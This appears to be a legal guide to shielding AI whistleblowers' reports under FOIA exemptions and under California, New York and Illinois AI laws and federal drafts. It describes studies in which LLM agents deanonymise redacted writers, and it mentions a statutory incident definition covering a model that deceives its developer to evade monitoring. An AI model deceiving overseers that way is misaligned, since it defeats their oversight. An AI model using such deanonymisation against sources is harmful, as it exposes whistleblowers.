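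A judge may still want proof that the exemption applies. In 2018 a Washington trial court rejected the same department's use of it in another case because the department had not explained, among other things, how close the source was to the alleged misconduct. If the source is an AI evaluator, that explanation could reveal who wrote the report. The agency can offer to show the explanation to the judge privately, as the government did in a 2004 case with a sworn statement from the source.

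Exemption 7(D) covers much more in a criminal investigation by a criminal law enforcement authority, a term courts have applied to inspectors general as well as the FBI. The agency may then withhold everything the confidential source supplied, including parts that could not identify anyone. Here, that could mean all 20 pages, even the test results. But the foreseeable harm rule still applies, so the officer should ask whether releasing a table of scores would expose the evaluator or discourage others from coming forward.

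The company could also test a suspicion by requesting "all reports submitted by" a named employee. Refusing to release a report would confirm that one existed. Agencies can instead refuse to confirm or deny that they have such records, which lawyers call a Glomar response. This works only if the agency gives the same answer when it has no such records.

### Why removing the name may not be enough

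Courts have long accepted that facts can identify a source. The Department of Justice's examples include the time and place of a meeting, a detail only one person could have supplied, and information that would narrow the possibilities "to a limited group of individuals". In a 2000 decision about a kidnapping and murder, the Tenth Circuit protected what witnesses had told the FBI because they lived in a small town where most people knew one another. An AI company's safety team may be even smaller. If four people ran a test and only one objected to the results, naming the test could identify that person.

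AI models have made this problem worse, because they can search for clues that a records officer would miss. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, at a cost of $1 to $4 a person. It also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

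Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people and tested several redaction defences on 143 whose subjects at least one AI system could already identify. Software that masked names and other standard identifiers left 85.3% of the 143 identifiable to at least one system. It missed ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time. Removing phrases that a specially trained model had marked as revealing worked better, cutting the systems' average success rate from 75.1% to 35.1% while changing less than 3% of the text.

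The people in both studies had described themselves publicly online, so the results probably exaggerate the danger to an obscure employee. But an employer has information that the AI systems lacked. It knows who worked on the test, can check who opened the files, and can compare the report with years of internal messages.

Writing style can also reveal who wrote a report. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave AI models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Many AI safety researchers publish in the same field, so these reviewers are an unusually close comparison for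 AI whistleblowers.

The danger depends mainly on how much of a person's writing the model has already seen. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but none by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. A junior engineer with no publications would therefore be fairly safe from this method, unlike a well-known researcher. Very short texts were also harder to attribute, at least among the short stories in the study.

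A records officer could use this evidence in court. In 2010 a federal court in Texas let the Department of Labor withhold a witness's handwritten statement because handwriting analysis could link it to the author. The same reasoning should apply to several paragraphs of distinctive prose by a published researcher, but not to a table of scores, which has hardly any style. Having an author should not be enough to justify withholding a document, because every document has one and FOIA would then require agencies to release almost nothing.

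FOIA lets the officer remove words but not rewrite them, so the evaluator has to disguise the style before sending the report. Disguising the style helps only partly. When Desai and colleagues had an AI model rewrite a set of private peer reviews, two models' success at identifying the reviewers fell from about 41% to about 15%. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found that rewriting tools had a negligible effect when tested on anonymous prompts to AI systems. Using a commercial AI model also sends the text to the company that runs it, which could be the evaluator's own employer. A short, plain report with the evidence in tables probably protects the evaluator better.

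### How agencies lost their broad exemption for security material

An agency needs grounds other than privacy and source confidentiality to withhold instructions for making a weapon. Until 2011 agencies often relied on Exemption 2 to withhold unclassified security material, although its text covers only records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 the D.C. Circuit had extended it to documents that were mainly internal and could help people evade the law, a broad reading that lawyers called "High 2".

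The Supreme Court narrowed Exemption 2 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, had asked for data and maps showing how far apart the Navy had to store explosives there to prevent a chain reaction. The Navy refused because the maps could show an attacker the best targets. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for eight justices, held that "personnel" in the exemption refers to human resources, such as hiring, pay and discipline, so the exemption did not cover the explosives data and maps. She accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in keeping the maps secret, but noted that agencies had cited Exemption 2 more than 72,000 times in 2009 and that the Forest Service had wrongly used it to withhold the locations of birds' nests.

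Justice Stephen Breyer, the only dissenter, would have kept a reading that courts and agencies had followed for 30 years. He worried that building plans, passwords and safe combinations might not fit any other exemption. Kagan answered that Congress could write a new one.

Even before *Milner*, High 2 might not have covered the evaluator's transcripts, because they came from an AI company and were not internal to the agency. It would have been more useful for protecting the agency's own work on the transcripts, such as a staff guide to reproducing the dangerous answers. After *Milner*, the agency needs another basis for withholding both the transcripts and its own work. The ruling disrupted so much established practice that the Department of Justice issued *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling*, which gives guidance on alternatives.

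### What is left for hazardous information

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Kagan pointed out that officials can generally classify a document even after someone requests it, so an agency does not have to classify every report on arrival. Under Executive Order 13526, which she cited, officials may classify information about weapons of mass destruction, so transcripts about making a nerve agent could qualify.

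Classifying a whistleblower's report raises two problems. The executive order on classification covers only information that the US government owns, controls or had someone produce for it, and a requester could argue that a private company's transcripts are none of these. Classification would also prevent the agency from showing the transcripts to a state investigator or outside expert who lacked a security clearance, although those people might be the ones able to act on them.

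Exemption 7(F) is the best fit if the report is a law enforcement record. It applies when release "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". In 2015 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency does not have to name the people at risk, so the Department of Homeland Security could withhold a plan for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency. An agency that can explain how three pages of instructions would help someone make a weapon should meet this standard.

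The harder question is again whether the agency compiled the pages for law enforcement. In a separate opinion in *Milner*, Justice Samuel Alito argued that law enforcement includes preventing crime and maintaining security, not just investigating offences. The D.C. Circuit adopted that view in a 2014 case about dams on the US–Mexico border, and let the agency that manages them withhold flood maps under Exemption 7(F). According to the Department of Justice's guide, that agency had a statutory duty to promote dam safety. An AI standards office could make a similar argument if Congress had given it a duty to prevent the misuse of models. Without such a duty, its claim would be much weaker.

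Exemption 7(A) protects records whose release could interfere with enforcement proceedings. The Department of Justice notes that courts interpret "proceedings" broadly, so the exemption could cover the transcripts during an investigation. But it lasts only while proceedings are under way or expected, and instructions for making a pathogen are still dangerous after the case closes.

Exemption 7(E) protects techniques and procedures for law enforcement investigations, along with some guidelines. It might cover the government's method of testing an AI model for violations. It would not normally cover the model's answers, because they are evidence rather than an investigator's technique. According to the Department of Justice, a trial judge in the litigation over execution drugs rejected the government's use of 7(E) because buying the drugs was unrelated to investigating or prosecuting anyone.

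Judges have sometimes applied 7(E) flexibly. In the dam case, the D.C. Circuit also let the agency withhold emergency plans under this exemption, partly because an investigation of a dam failure might uncover sabotage. The Eighth Circuit's *T. Keith Fogg v. IRS* (2024) suggests that this was close to the limit. The court let the IRS withhold special procedures for checking callers' identities, but stressed that an agency that does both administrative and enforcement work needs close scrutiny.

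Suppose the evaluator sends the three pages to a federal standards office. No one has classified them, and the office has no law to enforce. The model's answers may not be commercial information, so Exemption 4 may not help either. The office could have no clear basis for withholding instructions that everyone agrees are dangerous. It could refer the report to the FBI, but that would help only if the FBI had a real law enforcement use for it.

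### Filling the gap with an Exemption 3 statute

Exemption 3 lets Congress close gaps like this one by passing a law that keeps particular information confidential. The law must leave the agency no discretion to release the information, set criteria for withholding it, or name the types of information to be withheld. Statutes enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also specifically cite FOIA's Exemption 3 paragraph, section 552(b)(3) of title 5. A new AI law that told an agency to keep reports "confidential" without this citation would not qualify, however clear its purpose.

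The SEC's whistleblower provision, section 78u-6(h)(2) of title 15, shows how a statute can protect a reporter's identity. Congress enacted it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. With limited exceptions, it bars SEC staff from disclosing information "which could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". This can include a test date or a distinctive paragraph as well as a name. The provision states that it is an Exemption 3 statute and cites the relevant part of FOIA. The SEC does not have to prove a promise of confidentiality or weigh the public interest. The protection has no expiry date, but it covers only people who report possible securities violations to the SEC in the way its rules require. An evaluator could use it to report that their company misled investors about safety, but probably not to report a dangerous but lawful plan.

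The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects both hazardous information and the identity of the person who submits it. Under section 673 of title 6, qualifying information that someone voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security "shall be exempt from disclosure under section 552 of title 5". The law has no expiry date. The submitter must include an express statement asking for protection, a requirement that an evaluator could easily overlook. The information must also concern the security of critical infrastructure. A transcript explaining how to disable a power grid might qualify, but one about making a pathogen is a weaker fit. The act also restricts the direct use of submitted information in civil lawsuits without the submitter's written consent, which could be awkward for an evaluator who wants the government to sue.

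Chemical facility security law is the closest model for protecting the transcripts. Under section 623 of title 6, vulnerability assessments, site security plans and related records "shall be given protections from public disclosure", and FOIA does not apply to them. The officer does not have to show that the information is commercially valuable or that the agency enforces criminal law, because Congress defined the protected material by type.

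But the chemical security programme is not a safe basis for withholding anything new, because Congress let its authority expire on July 28, 2023, and had not restored it two years later. Anyone relying on section 623 should check its current status and whether it still protects assessments that companies submitted before the lapse. A drafter who borrows the wording for AI should say that confidentiality continues even if the reporting programme ends.

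### Applying the exemptions to the three sets of pages

An enforcement agency should withhold the two identity pages under Exemption 7(D) and cite 7(C) as a second basis. Any other agency will have to rely on Exemption 6 unless a special statute applies. The officer should remove the colleagues' names and addresses from the emails and also check the distribution list. Even with the names hidden, the company could use a list of five recipients to work out which version of the message the evaluator kept.

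The transcripts need closer editing. Suppose one contains a request for help with a toxin, an eight-step reply, and the evaluator's note that the safeguard failed on the third attempt. An enforcement agency could withhold the eight steps under Exemption 7(F), along with any wording in the request that would help others defeat the safeguard. It should normally release the note and the general subject, because they show the failure without explaining how to repeat it. After deciding which lines are exempt, the agency must also consider whether it can release parts of them without causing foreseeable harm. In *Rudometkin*, the D.C. Circuit sent a case back because the government had not done this.

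| Content | Best federal exemption | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's name and role, held by an enforcement agency | 7(D) | The agency must prove an express or implied promise of confidentiality |
| Evaluator's name and role, held by another agency | 6 | The officer must weigh privacy against the public interest |
| Facts or prose that point to the evaluator | 7(D), or Exemption 3 through the SEC provision | An officer may not recognise the clues, or may remove evidence the public needs |
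| Colleagues' names in emails | 7(C) or 6 | Evidence of government misconduct can strengthen the case for release |
| Hazardous transcripts, held by an enforcement agency | 7(F) | The agency must show a law enforcement purpose |
| Hazardous transcripts, held by another agency | 1, or an Exemption 3 statute that fits | Officials may be unable to classify a company's information, and the existing statutes fit AI output poorly |

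## Consulting the company without exposing the whistleblower

A records officer who has matched the evaluator's 20 pages to FOIA's exemptions may still lack facts needed to decide what to release, such as whether the company has already published one of the test scores or whether a competitor could use it. The company is best placed to answer, and federal agencies have a standard procedure for asking, but the procedure is designed for information that the business sent in itself. An AI company that gets a letter about pages it never gave the government will realise that somebody else did, and it may be able to work out who from the pages.

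### How agencies normally consult a business

An agency's duty to warn a business before releasing its information comes from Executive Order 12600, which President Ronald Reagan signed in June 1987, and from the regulations that agencies adopted to carry it out, rather than from FOIA itself. Under the order, an agency must give submitter notice when it may have to release records that arguably fall within Exemption 4, and must allow the submitter a reasonable time to object (Reagan Library, 1987). If the agency rejects the objections, it must explain why in writing a reasonable number of days before it releases the information. The order still refers to "substantial competitive harm", the test that the Supreme Court dropped in 2019, but agencies continue to follow its procedure.

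The time a submitter has to object to disclosure varies by agency. The Department of Commerce's rule, *Confidential commercial information* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives a submitter seven working days, or ten if it asks for more time. If the department rejects the objection, it waits another seven or ten working days before releasing anything. The Department of Labor's rule, which has the same title in the eCFR, allows a "reasonable time". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally allows 30 calendar days, according to FindLaw's copy of its rule. At Commerce and Labor, a submitter that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

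The notice itself can help the company identify the whistleblower. The Commerce and Labor rules let the agency either describe the information or enclose copies. Castellano writes in *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act* that the agency typically sends a form letter with the request and the documents it intends to release. A company that received the evaluator's test results this way could compare them with its own files, see which version had left the company, and check who had opened it.

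### What the Trade Secrets Act forbids

The Trade Secrets Act usually prevents an officer from releasing the training methods for the public's benefit, even though FOIA's exemptions are optional. *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (18 U.S.C. § 1905, 2021) says that a federal employee who reveals a business's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their job. The act also covers some private-sector employees assigned to an agency, which could include an engineer on loan from another AI company. It does not apply to the evaluator, the journalist or state officials.

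An employee who discloses information by honest mistake is unlikely to have committed a crime. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property* explains that prosecutors must prove the employee knew that a law, regulation or official policy prohibited the disclosure. In practice, the act matters more as a limit on what the agency as a whole may do.

How much the act limits the agency depends on how closely its coverage matches that of Exemption 4. The Department of Justice's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) describes the act as covering "the same sort of information". The D.C. Circuit went further in 1995, saying that once a business shows that its material falls within Exemption 4, the act prevents the government from releasing it. The Fifth Circuit later quoted that passage from a company's brief. The Seventh Circuit had suggested in 1984 that the act covers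 less than the exemption, which would leave agencies some discretion. An officer in Washington should assume that the agency has no discretion unless another statute or a properly adopted regulation authorises the release.

The act alone does not justify withholding information. The Department of Justice does not consider it an Exemption 3 statute, because it forbids only disclosures that are not "authorized by law". If no exemption covers a passage, FOIA requires the agency to release it, which makes the disclosure authorized by law. The officer therefore has to decide whether Exemption 4 applies before considering the act.

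### The company's right to sue

A business can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its information. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit, and the leading case is *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). In May 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency told the carmaker Chrysler that someone had requested two documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware: Chrysler's affirmative action programme and the government's report on a complaint investigation. Nine days later Chrysler objected and asked for a copy of the investigation report, which it had never seen. The agency decided to release both documents. On the day they were due out, Chrysler sued and obtained a temporary order blocking the release.

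The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Chrysler's main argument. FOIA's exemptions do not oblige an agency to withhold anything, so a company cannot use them to block a release. The Trade Secrets Act does not give companies a right to sue either. But the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, allows courts to set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law", which includes a release that violates the Trade Secrets Act. The justices did not decide whether Chrysler's documents were protected and returned the case to the appeals court.

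Reverse-FOIA suits are hard to win. As Castellano explains, the company has to prove that the agency should withhold the information, and judges defer to the agency's decision unless it is arbitrary, unsupported by the evidence or unlawful. A company is therefore better off persuading the agency to withhold the information when the notice arrives. If the agency agrees and the requester sues, the company can often join the case on the agency's side.

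A lawsuit by the company could also expose the evaluator, because judges normally review the agency's decision using the file the agency compiled, and that file may explain how the agency obtained the pages. The officer should keep notes about the evaluator separate from the reasoning about trade secrets, and the agency's lawyers should be ready to ask the court to seal anything that could identify the evaluator.

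### Does the company have a right to notice?

Read literally, the executive order gives the AI company no right to be notified. It defines a submitter as anyone who "provides" confidential commercial information to the government, and here the whistleblower provided it. When the order was new, the Department of Justice likewise described it as a procedure for notifying "those who submit business information". On this reading, the officer may have to notify the whistleblower instead.

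The agency rules are less clear. At Commerce, a submitter is anyone outside the federal government from whom the department obtains the information "directly or indirectly", and the Department of Labor's rule, in eCFR's *Production or Disclosure of Information or Materials* (2017), uses the same phrase. The company could argue that the department obtained the company's training methods from it indirectly, through the evaluator. The officer could reply that "indirectly" was meant to cover a business that passes information through a contractor, not one whose employee copied pages without permission. The company's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the owner is the one harmed if a secret gets out. A cautious officer should assume that a court might accept it.

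The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a rule that clearly includes owners of the information. Under eCFR's *Definitions*, an "affected business" includes any business that could be expected to claim confidentiality if it knew that the EPA proposed to disclose the information. eCFR's *Initial action by EPA office* requires staff to contact such a business even if it has never made a claim. When a FOIA request is pending, they must do so by telephone or something equally fast, and the business has three working days to make a claim. It has 15 working days to comment once it receives a written notice. That notice invites comments on why and roughly when somebody gave the information to the EPA, which would make a company that had sent nothing suspicious. Copying this rule into an AI law would give the owner a fair hearing, but the company would very likely learn of the report.

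Under the executive order and the Commerce and Labor rules, the officer does not have to notify the company about information that the agency has decided to withhold or that is already lawfully public. The two departments' rules refer to "information" rather than whole documents, so the officer can decide passage by passage. If the seven pages on training methods clearly fall within Exemption 4, the officer can withhold them without contacting anyone. A sentence about managers approving a release is probably not commercial information, so it does not require notice either. The difficult passages are those that Exemption 4 might cover but the agency might still release, such as the safety test scores.

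Withholding the information may only delay the notice. Both departments' rules also require an agency to notify the submitter promptly if a requester sues for confidential commercial information, and the exception for withheld information does not apply to this requirement. If the company counts as an indirect submitter, it could learn of the report when the journalist sues. It could also read about the lawsuit, because court complaints are usually public.

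The executive order states that nobody can enforce it in court, so the company could not sue merely because an officer ignored it. The agency's own regulation is a stronger basis for a complaint, because the company could argue that releasing its information without the required notice was itself unlawful.

### Retaliation files, where the employer already knows

The Department of Labor has long handled files that contain both a whistleblower's complaint and an employer's secrets. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under many federal laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley. OSHA's 2022 investigations manual, still listed in its *Policy Documents* in 2026, requires staff to tell the employer about the complaint, its allegations and the substance of the evidence. Staff usually do this by sending a redacted copy. An evaluator who files a retaliation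 complaint therefore cannot remain anonymous to the company.

OSHA anticipates that complainants may hand over their employers' confidential documents, sometimes without permission. Staff must process business information in those documents under Exemption 4 and the executive order, even if the complainant asks for copies. The manual refers to consulting the "submitter" but does not explain what to do when an employee submits documents that belong to the employer. It recommends that the consultation letter enclose copies of the disputed material and allow 5 to 10 calendar days for a reply. Sending that letter to the employer does little additional harm to a complainant whose employer already has the complaint, but a similar letter about a confidential safety report could expose its author.

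Other parts of OSHA's practice would work well for AI reports. When even redacted documents could expose a confidential witness or lead to retaliation, staff may give the employer a summary instead. They also remove what the manual calls contextual identifiers, such as job titles, hire dates and parcel tracking numbers. If a file contains only a little business information that did not affect the outcome, staff can leave it out of the response and let the requester ask for it separately. This avoids consulting the company over material the requester probably doesn't want. Seven pages out of 20 is too much to leave out this way, but an officer can still ask a journalist whether they would accept a response without trade secrets.

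### The officer's choices

Withholding all 20 pages without notifying the company is quick and protects the evaluator best in the short term. But it ignores the duty to release segregable parts, and the agency might lose in court without sworn evidence from the company. A better option is to withhold without notice only the pages that are clearly exempt.

A Glomar response, which refuses to confirm or deny that the report exists, is sensible when a request names the evaluator. OSHA gives this response to requests about a particular complainant whose case is not publicly known, sometimes even after the case has closed. OSHA does not give it when a request names an employer, or once anyone involved has publicised the investigation. Treating requests that name an employer differently works for retaliation files because the employer already knows about the complaint. With a safety report, confirming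 that someone at the company has reported could be enough to start a search for the source.

An enforcement agency could argue that at a company with a very small safety team, admitting that a report exists would expose a confidential source. OSHA accepts a similar argument in rare cases, when the answer to a narrow request would reveal whether someone was a confidential witness. The argument is weaker for a company with thousands of employees and hundreds of possible sources. Accepting it would also prevent the public from seeing any of the test results or finding out whether the agency had received a warning.

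Asking the company about categories of information is less risky than showing it the pages. An agency could ask every large AI developer once a year whether it publishes its safety scores, training methods and computing figures, and how it protects any it does not publish. A question sent to a single company the week after a journalist's request would be almost as revealing as a normal notice. The executive order supports asking about categories because it allows agencies to designate classes of information that they will treat as if the submitter had marked them confidential. The agency would learn from the answers what each company normally keeps secret, but not whether it had already disclosed a particular score.

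An enforcement agency may prefer to wait until it has opened an investigation and the company knows about it, because it can then demand the same test records from the company. The company becomes the submitter of the copies it produces, so the officer can consult it about them without mentioning the evaluator's copies. Exemption 7(A) may cover the pages while the investigation continues. But the agency may never open a case, and a standards office usually lacks the power to open one. FOIA's deadline keeps running during the delay, and the public may wait years for information about a current danger.

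Consulting the whistleblower's lawyer first has few disadvantages. The lawyer may know that only four people saw a particular chart, or that the company has already found out who wrote the report. If the evaluator counts as the submitter, the order may require the consultation anyway. But the lawyer cannot release the company's secrets, and may ask the officer to remove more than the exemptions allow. Some evaluators have no lawyer, and an anonymous one may have left no contact details. A reporting form that offers a secure reply address would help.

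### A request worked through in working days

Suppose an office in the Department of Commerce holds the federal copy of the invented report, and a journalist asks for any employee reports about the company's safety tests. FOIA gives the office 20 working days to decide what to release and tell the journalist. In unusual circumstances it can take 10 more. The Department of Labor's definition of those circumstances in the eCFR, which follows the wording of FOIA, includes consulting another agency with a substantial interest in the request, but not consulting a company. The officer has a good reason to consult another agency, because three of the report's pages contain hazardous transcripts.

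| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The office receives the request. |
| 1 | The officer asks the journalist whether a response without trade secrets would be enough, and calls the evaluator's lawyer. |
| 3 | The officer sends the transcripts to an agency with weapons expertise and informs the journalist that the deadline is now day 30. |
| 5 | The lawyer points out that only four people had access to one of the tables. |
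| 6 | The officer decides to withhold the training methods, the names and the revealing table, and prepares a redacted copy of the other test results. |
| 7 | The officer mails the company only the redacted scores that Exemption 4 might cover, and warns the journalist of a possible delay. |
| 9 | The company receives the notice. Its objection is due on day 16, but it asks for the full ten days. |
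| 19 | The company objects. |
| 22 | The officer decides to release the scores, informs the journalist, releases the passages that did not need consultation, and mails the company an explanation. |
| 24 | The company receives the explanation. |
| 34 | The office releases the scores, unless a court has stopped it. |

Without the extra ten days, the officer would have had only one working day to consider the company's objection before the deadline. The company could have sued at any time after day 24 or, as Chrysler did, on the release date.

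The officer's most important decision, on day 6, is what to include in the notice to the company. By then the officer should have a firm view of which scores the agency is likely to release. Including those scores gives the company about five weeks' warning, but it will see them anyway when the journalist publishes them. If the notice includes scores that the agency later withholds, the company learns about the report and the public gets nothing in return. The officer should therefore leave out any passage they expect to withhold.

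An evaluator who works at the company can still use those five weeks to save performance reviews and other evidence for a retaliation claim before the company starts looking for the source. The officer should therefore tell the lawyer on day 5 when the notice is likely to arrive.

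## Writing a confidentiality clause: what AI laws and bills now say

When officers answer a federal records request, most of their work is matching each passage of a report to a general exemption. A legislature can spare them that work by writing a confidentiality clause for AI reports. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and members of Congress have proposed others. All of these laws and bills protect the safety information companies file about themselves more fully than they protect an employee's warning.

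New York's confidentiality clause is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027 as part of the RAISE Act. The main federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. They released the 269-page draft on June 4 to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). In July they introduced one part of it as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

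The table compares the five texts. An internal-use assessment is a company's summary of the catastrophic risks from using its own models in-house. Large developers must send one to the state about every three months.

| Law or bill | Is an employee's report exempt? | What else is exempt | Holder | Who must limit access, and to what | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if a covered employee made it under the act | Incident reports; internal-use assessments | Any agency under the state's records act | Office of Emergency Services: reports on internal use | Two, from January 2027: incidents and employee reports |
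| New York, section 1422 | Not by name | Incident reports; internal-use assessments | The receiving office, and government bodies it sends reports to | The receiving office: reports on internal use | Incidents, from January 2028 |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | Apparently intended, but the clause cites the wrong section | Incident reports; internal-use assessments; unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Both of those offices: reports on internal use | Incidents, by January 2029 |
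| June 2026 federal draft | No | Information that organisations share with the federal AI standards centre; audit reports | The centre | The centre: incident reports and companies' risk reports | Incidents, by January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Independent assessors' reports | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Under Secretary: incident reports and companies' risk reports | Incidents, by January 2028 |

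### California protects reports from some employees

Section 22757.13(f) exempts a covered employee's report from the California Public Records Act, whatever the report contains. If a journalist asks the Attorney General for the evaluator's 20 pages, the office can withhold all of them, including the six pages of test results. It does not have to show that anything in them is a trade secret, and it has no reason to consult the company. The clause does not say who must hold the report, so it should also cover a copy at another state agency.

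The protection depends on who wrote the report. Among whistleblower reports, the California Legislature exempted only those made by covered employees under the act's own whistleblower chapter. The same chapter preserves other employees' right to report violations under the state's general whistleblower law. If a software engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents found the evaluator's six pages and sent them to the Attorney General, the engineer would be within their rights, but the AI clause would not exempt the report. The clause would apply if the engineer reported a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, because it also exempts incident reports from members of the public.

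Anonymous reports are hard to handle for the same reason. The officer may not know whether the writer is a covered employee, although detailed test results would suggest so. If a requester sued, the agency might have to prove what the writer's job was, which is one of the facts it is trying to hide.

A requester could also argue that the clause doesn't cover a mistaken report, because the chapter protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger or violation exists. That argument should fail, because otherwise an officer could not answer a request until someone had investigated whether the evaluator was right to worry, which might take months.

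It is less clear what counts as the report. The evaluator's attachments probably do, since they arrived with it. An investigator's interview notes, or an email in which one official describes the report to another, fit the words "covered employee report" less easily. The Illinois General Assembly addressed this problem for company audits by exempting auditors' "work papers, notes, or derivative documents" held by the state. Neither Illinois nor California did the same for employee reports.

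An exemption from a public records law does not require officials to keep a report secret. Section 22757.13(f) prevents anyone from using the Public Records Act to demand the report, but it does not forbid the Attorney General to release it voluntarily. By contrast, the federal law on reports to the SEC bars staff from disclosing information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity. Only one clause in California's act requires an official to protect the "confidentiality of a covered employee", and it covers only what the Attorney General may put in an annual report.

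### New York protects reports of incidents

New York's section 1422 exempts internal-use assessments and reports of critical safety incidents "submitted to the office pursuant to this section", but it does not mention employee reports. The office, in the Department of Financial Services, accepts reports of these incidents from the public, so the exemption should cover an employee who reports one there. It would not cover an employee who writes to the state's Attorney General instead, because that report is not submitted to the office.

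It is also doubtful that the exemption would cover the evaluator's report, even at the right office. The evaluator alleges that a company broke its published safety framework, which a company can do for a long time before anything happens that counts as an incident. The New York State Senate requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An employee who has witnessed an incident should answer all four in that order, so that an officer can easily see that the exemption applies. An evaluator with only a failed test to report cannot truthfully fill in the form that way, so the officer would have to rely on the state's general exemptions.

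### Illinois cites the wrong section

The Illinois act mentions employee reports but cites the wrong section. Section 15(f)(5) exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Section 30 is a single sentence stating that the act's duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so nobody can make a report under it. The act's amendment to the Illinois Freedom of Information Act does not solve the problem, because it exempts only what Section 15(f) exempts.

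If a journalist sought the evaluator's report, the state would have the stronger case for withholding it under paragraph (5), despite the numbering error. "Covered employee" is a defined term, and apart from this exemption the act uses it only in the whistleblower provisions. Taking the number literally would leave the paragraph with no effect, a result courts usually try to avoid. The journalist could still argue that the paragraph exempts nothing, because courts tend to read exemptions from disclosure laws narrowly and a judge might say that the legislature should correct its numbering. An evaluator has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled, and a careful lawyer could not promise that the exemption will hold.

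Section 15(f)(1) is a possible fallback. It exempts any report of a critical safety incident submitted to the emergency management agency or the Attorney General, regardless of who submits it. This is broader than New York's clause because it also covers reports to the Attorney General.

The fallback is limited by the definition of an incident, most of which requires actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The evaluator's finding that a model helps with dangerous requests in tests fits no part of the definition. An employee who reports such a finding would therefore have no protection under the fallback until people had been hurt.

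The General Assembly could fix the clause by changing one number, so anyone advising an Illinois employee should check whether it has done so. If the number in Section 15(f)(5) is still 30, they should assume that the report may need one of the state's general exemptions to stay confidential.

### Who may open the file

A records exemption does not stop officials in other departments from opening a report. California, Illinois and New York each have a rule on internal access, but they wrote it for reports about companies' internal use of their models. California's rule binds only the Office of Emergency Services. Illinois uses nearly the same words but also binds the Attorney General. Both require officials to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". New York requires "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to staff "authorized to know",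 which is weaker because an agency can authorise as many people as it likes.

An employee in Illinois might be able to use the state's rule, because it covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", which could include an employee's report. If the evaluator had tested a model that the company was using only in-house, the Attorney General would arguably have to restrict access to the report. The argument against this reading is that the sentence comes right after one about companies' confidential submissions and was probably meant for those. In California, reading the rule to cover employees' reports would rarely help, because the act directs covered employees to the Attorney General and the access rule does not bind that office.

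Nothing in the three laws prevents an attorney general from adopting the same limits for employee reports as office policy, without waiting for a court to decide. But the next attorney general could drop the policy, so employees cannot be sure it will last. California and Illinois also set civil penalties only for developers, so an official who opened a report without good reason would not face a penalty under either act.

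### What Congress has proposed

Section 102 of the June draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Department of Commerce, a basis in statute. Information that a "covered entity" shares with the centre would be "exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3)", the citation a new Exemption 3 statute needs. But a covered entity must be a nonprofit, a private entity or a consortium with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate advanced AI. An individual evaluator with that ability would have only a weak argument for being a private entity, because everything else in the definition is an organisation.

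Adding employees to the definition would protect their reports, but the section would still bar federal, state and local governments from using shared information about a covered entity's own activity to regulate that activity. A company could therefore gain some protection against enforcement by volunteering its bad test results to the centre. If the evaluator then sent the same results, the government could act on the evaluator's copy, but the company might claim that officials had relied on its own. A drafter could prevent this dispute by stating that the ban does not apply to information the government also receives from someone else.

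Section 111(f) of the draft comes closer to protecting an individual. It would let members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents "confidentially" to the centre's director, who would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The draft's definition of an incident includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", even without an injury, so the evaluator's report would probably qualify. But section 111 contains no FOIA exemption, so a journalist could still request the report. The word "confidentially" could help the agency show that it had promised privacy, which matters under Exemption 4 and for confidential sources under Exemption 7(D), but the officer would still have to prove that the report met the exemptions' other requirements.

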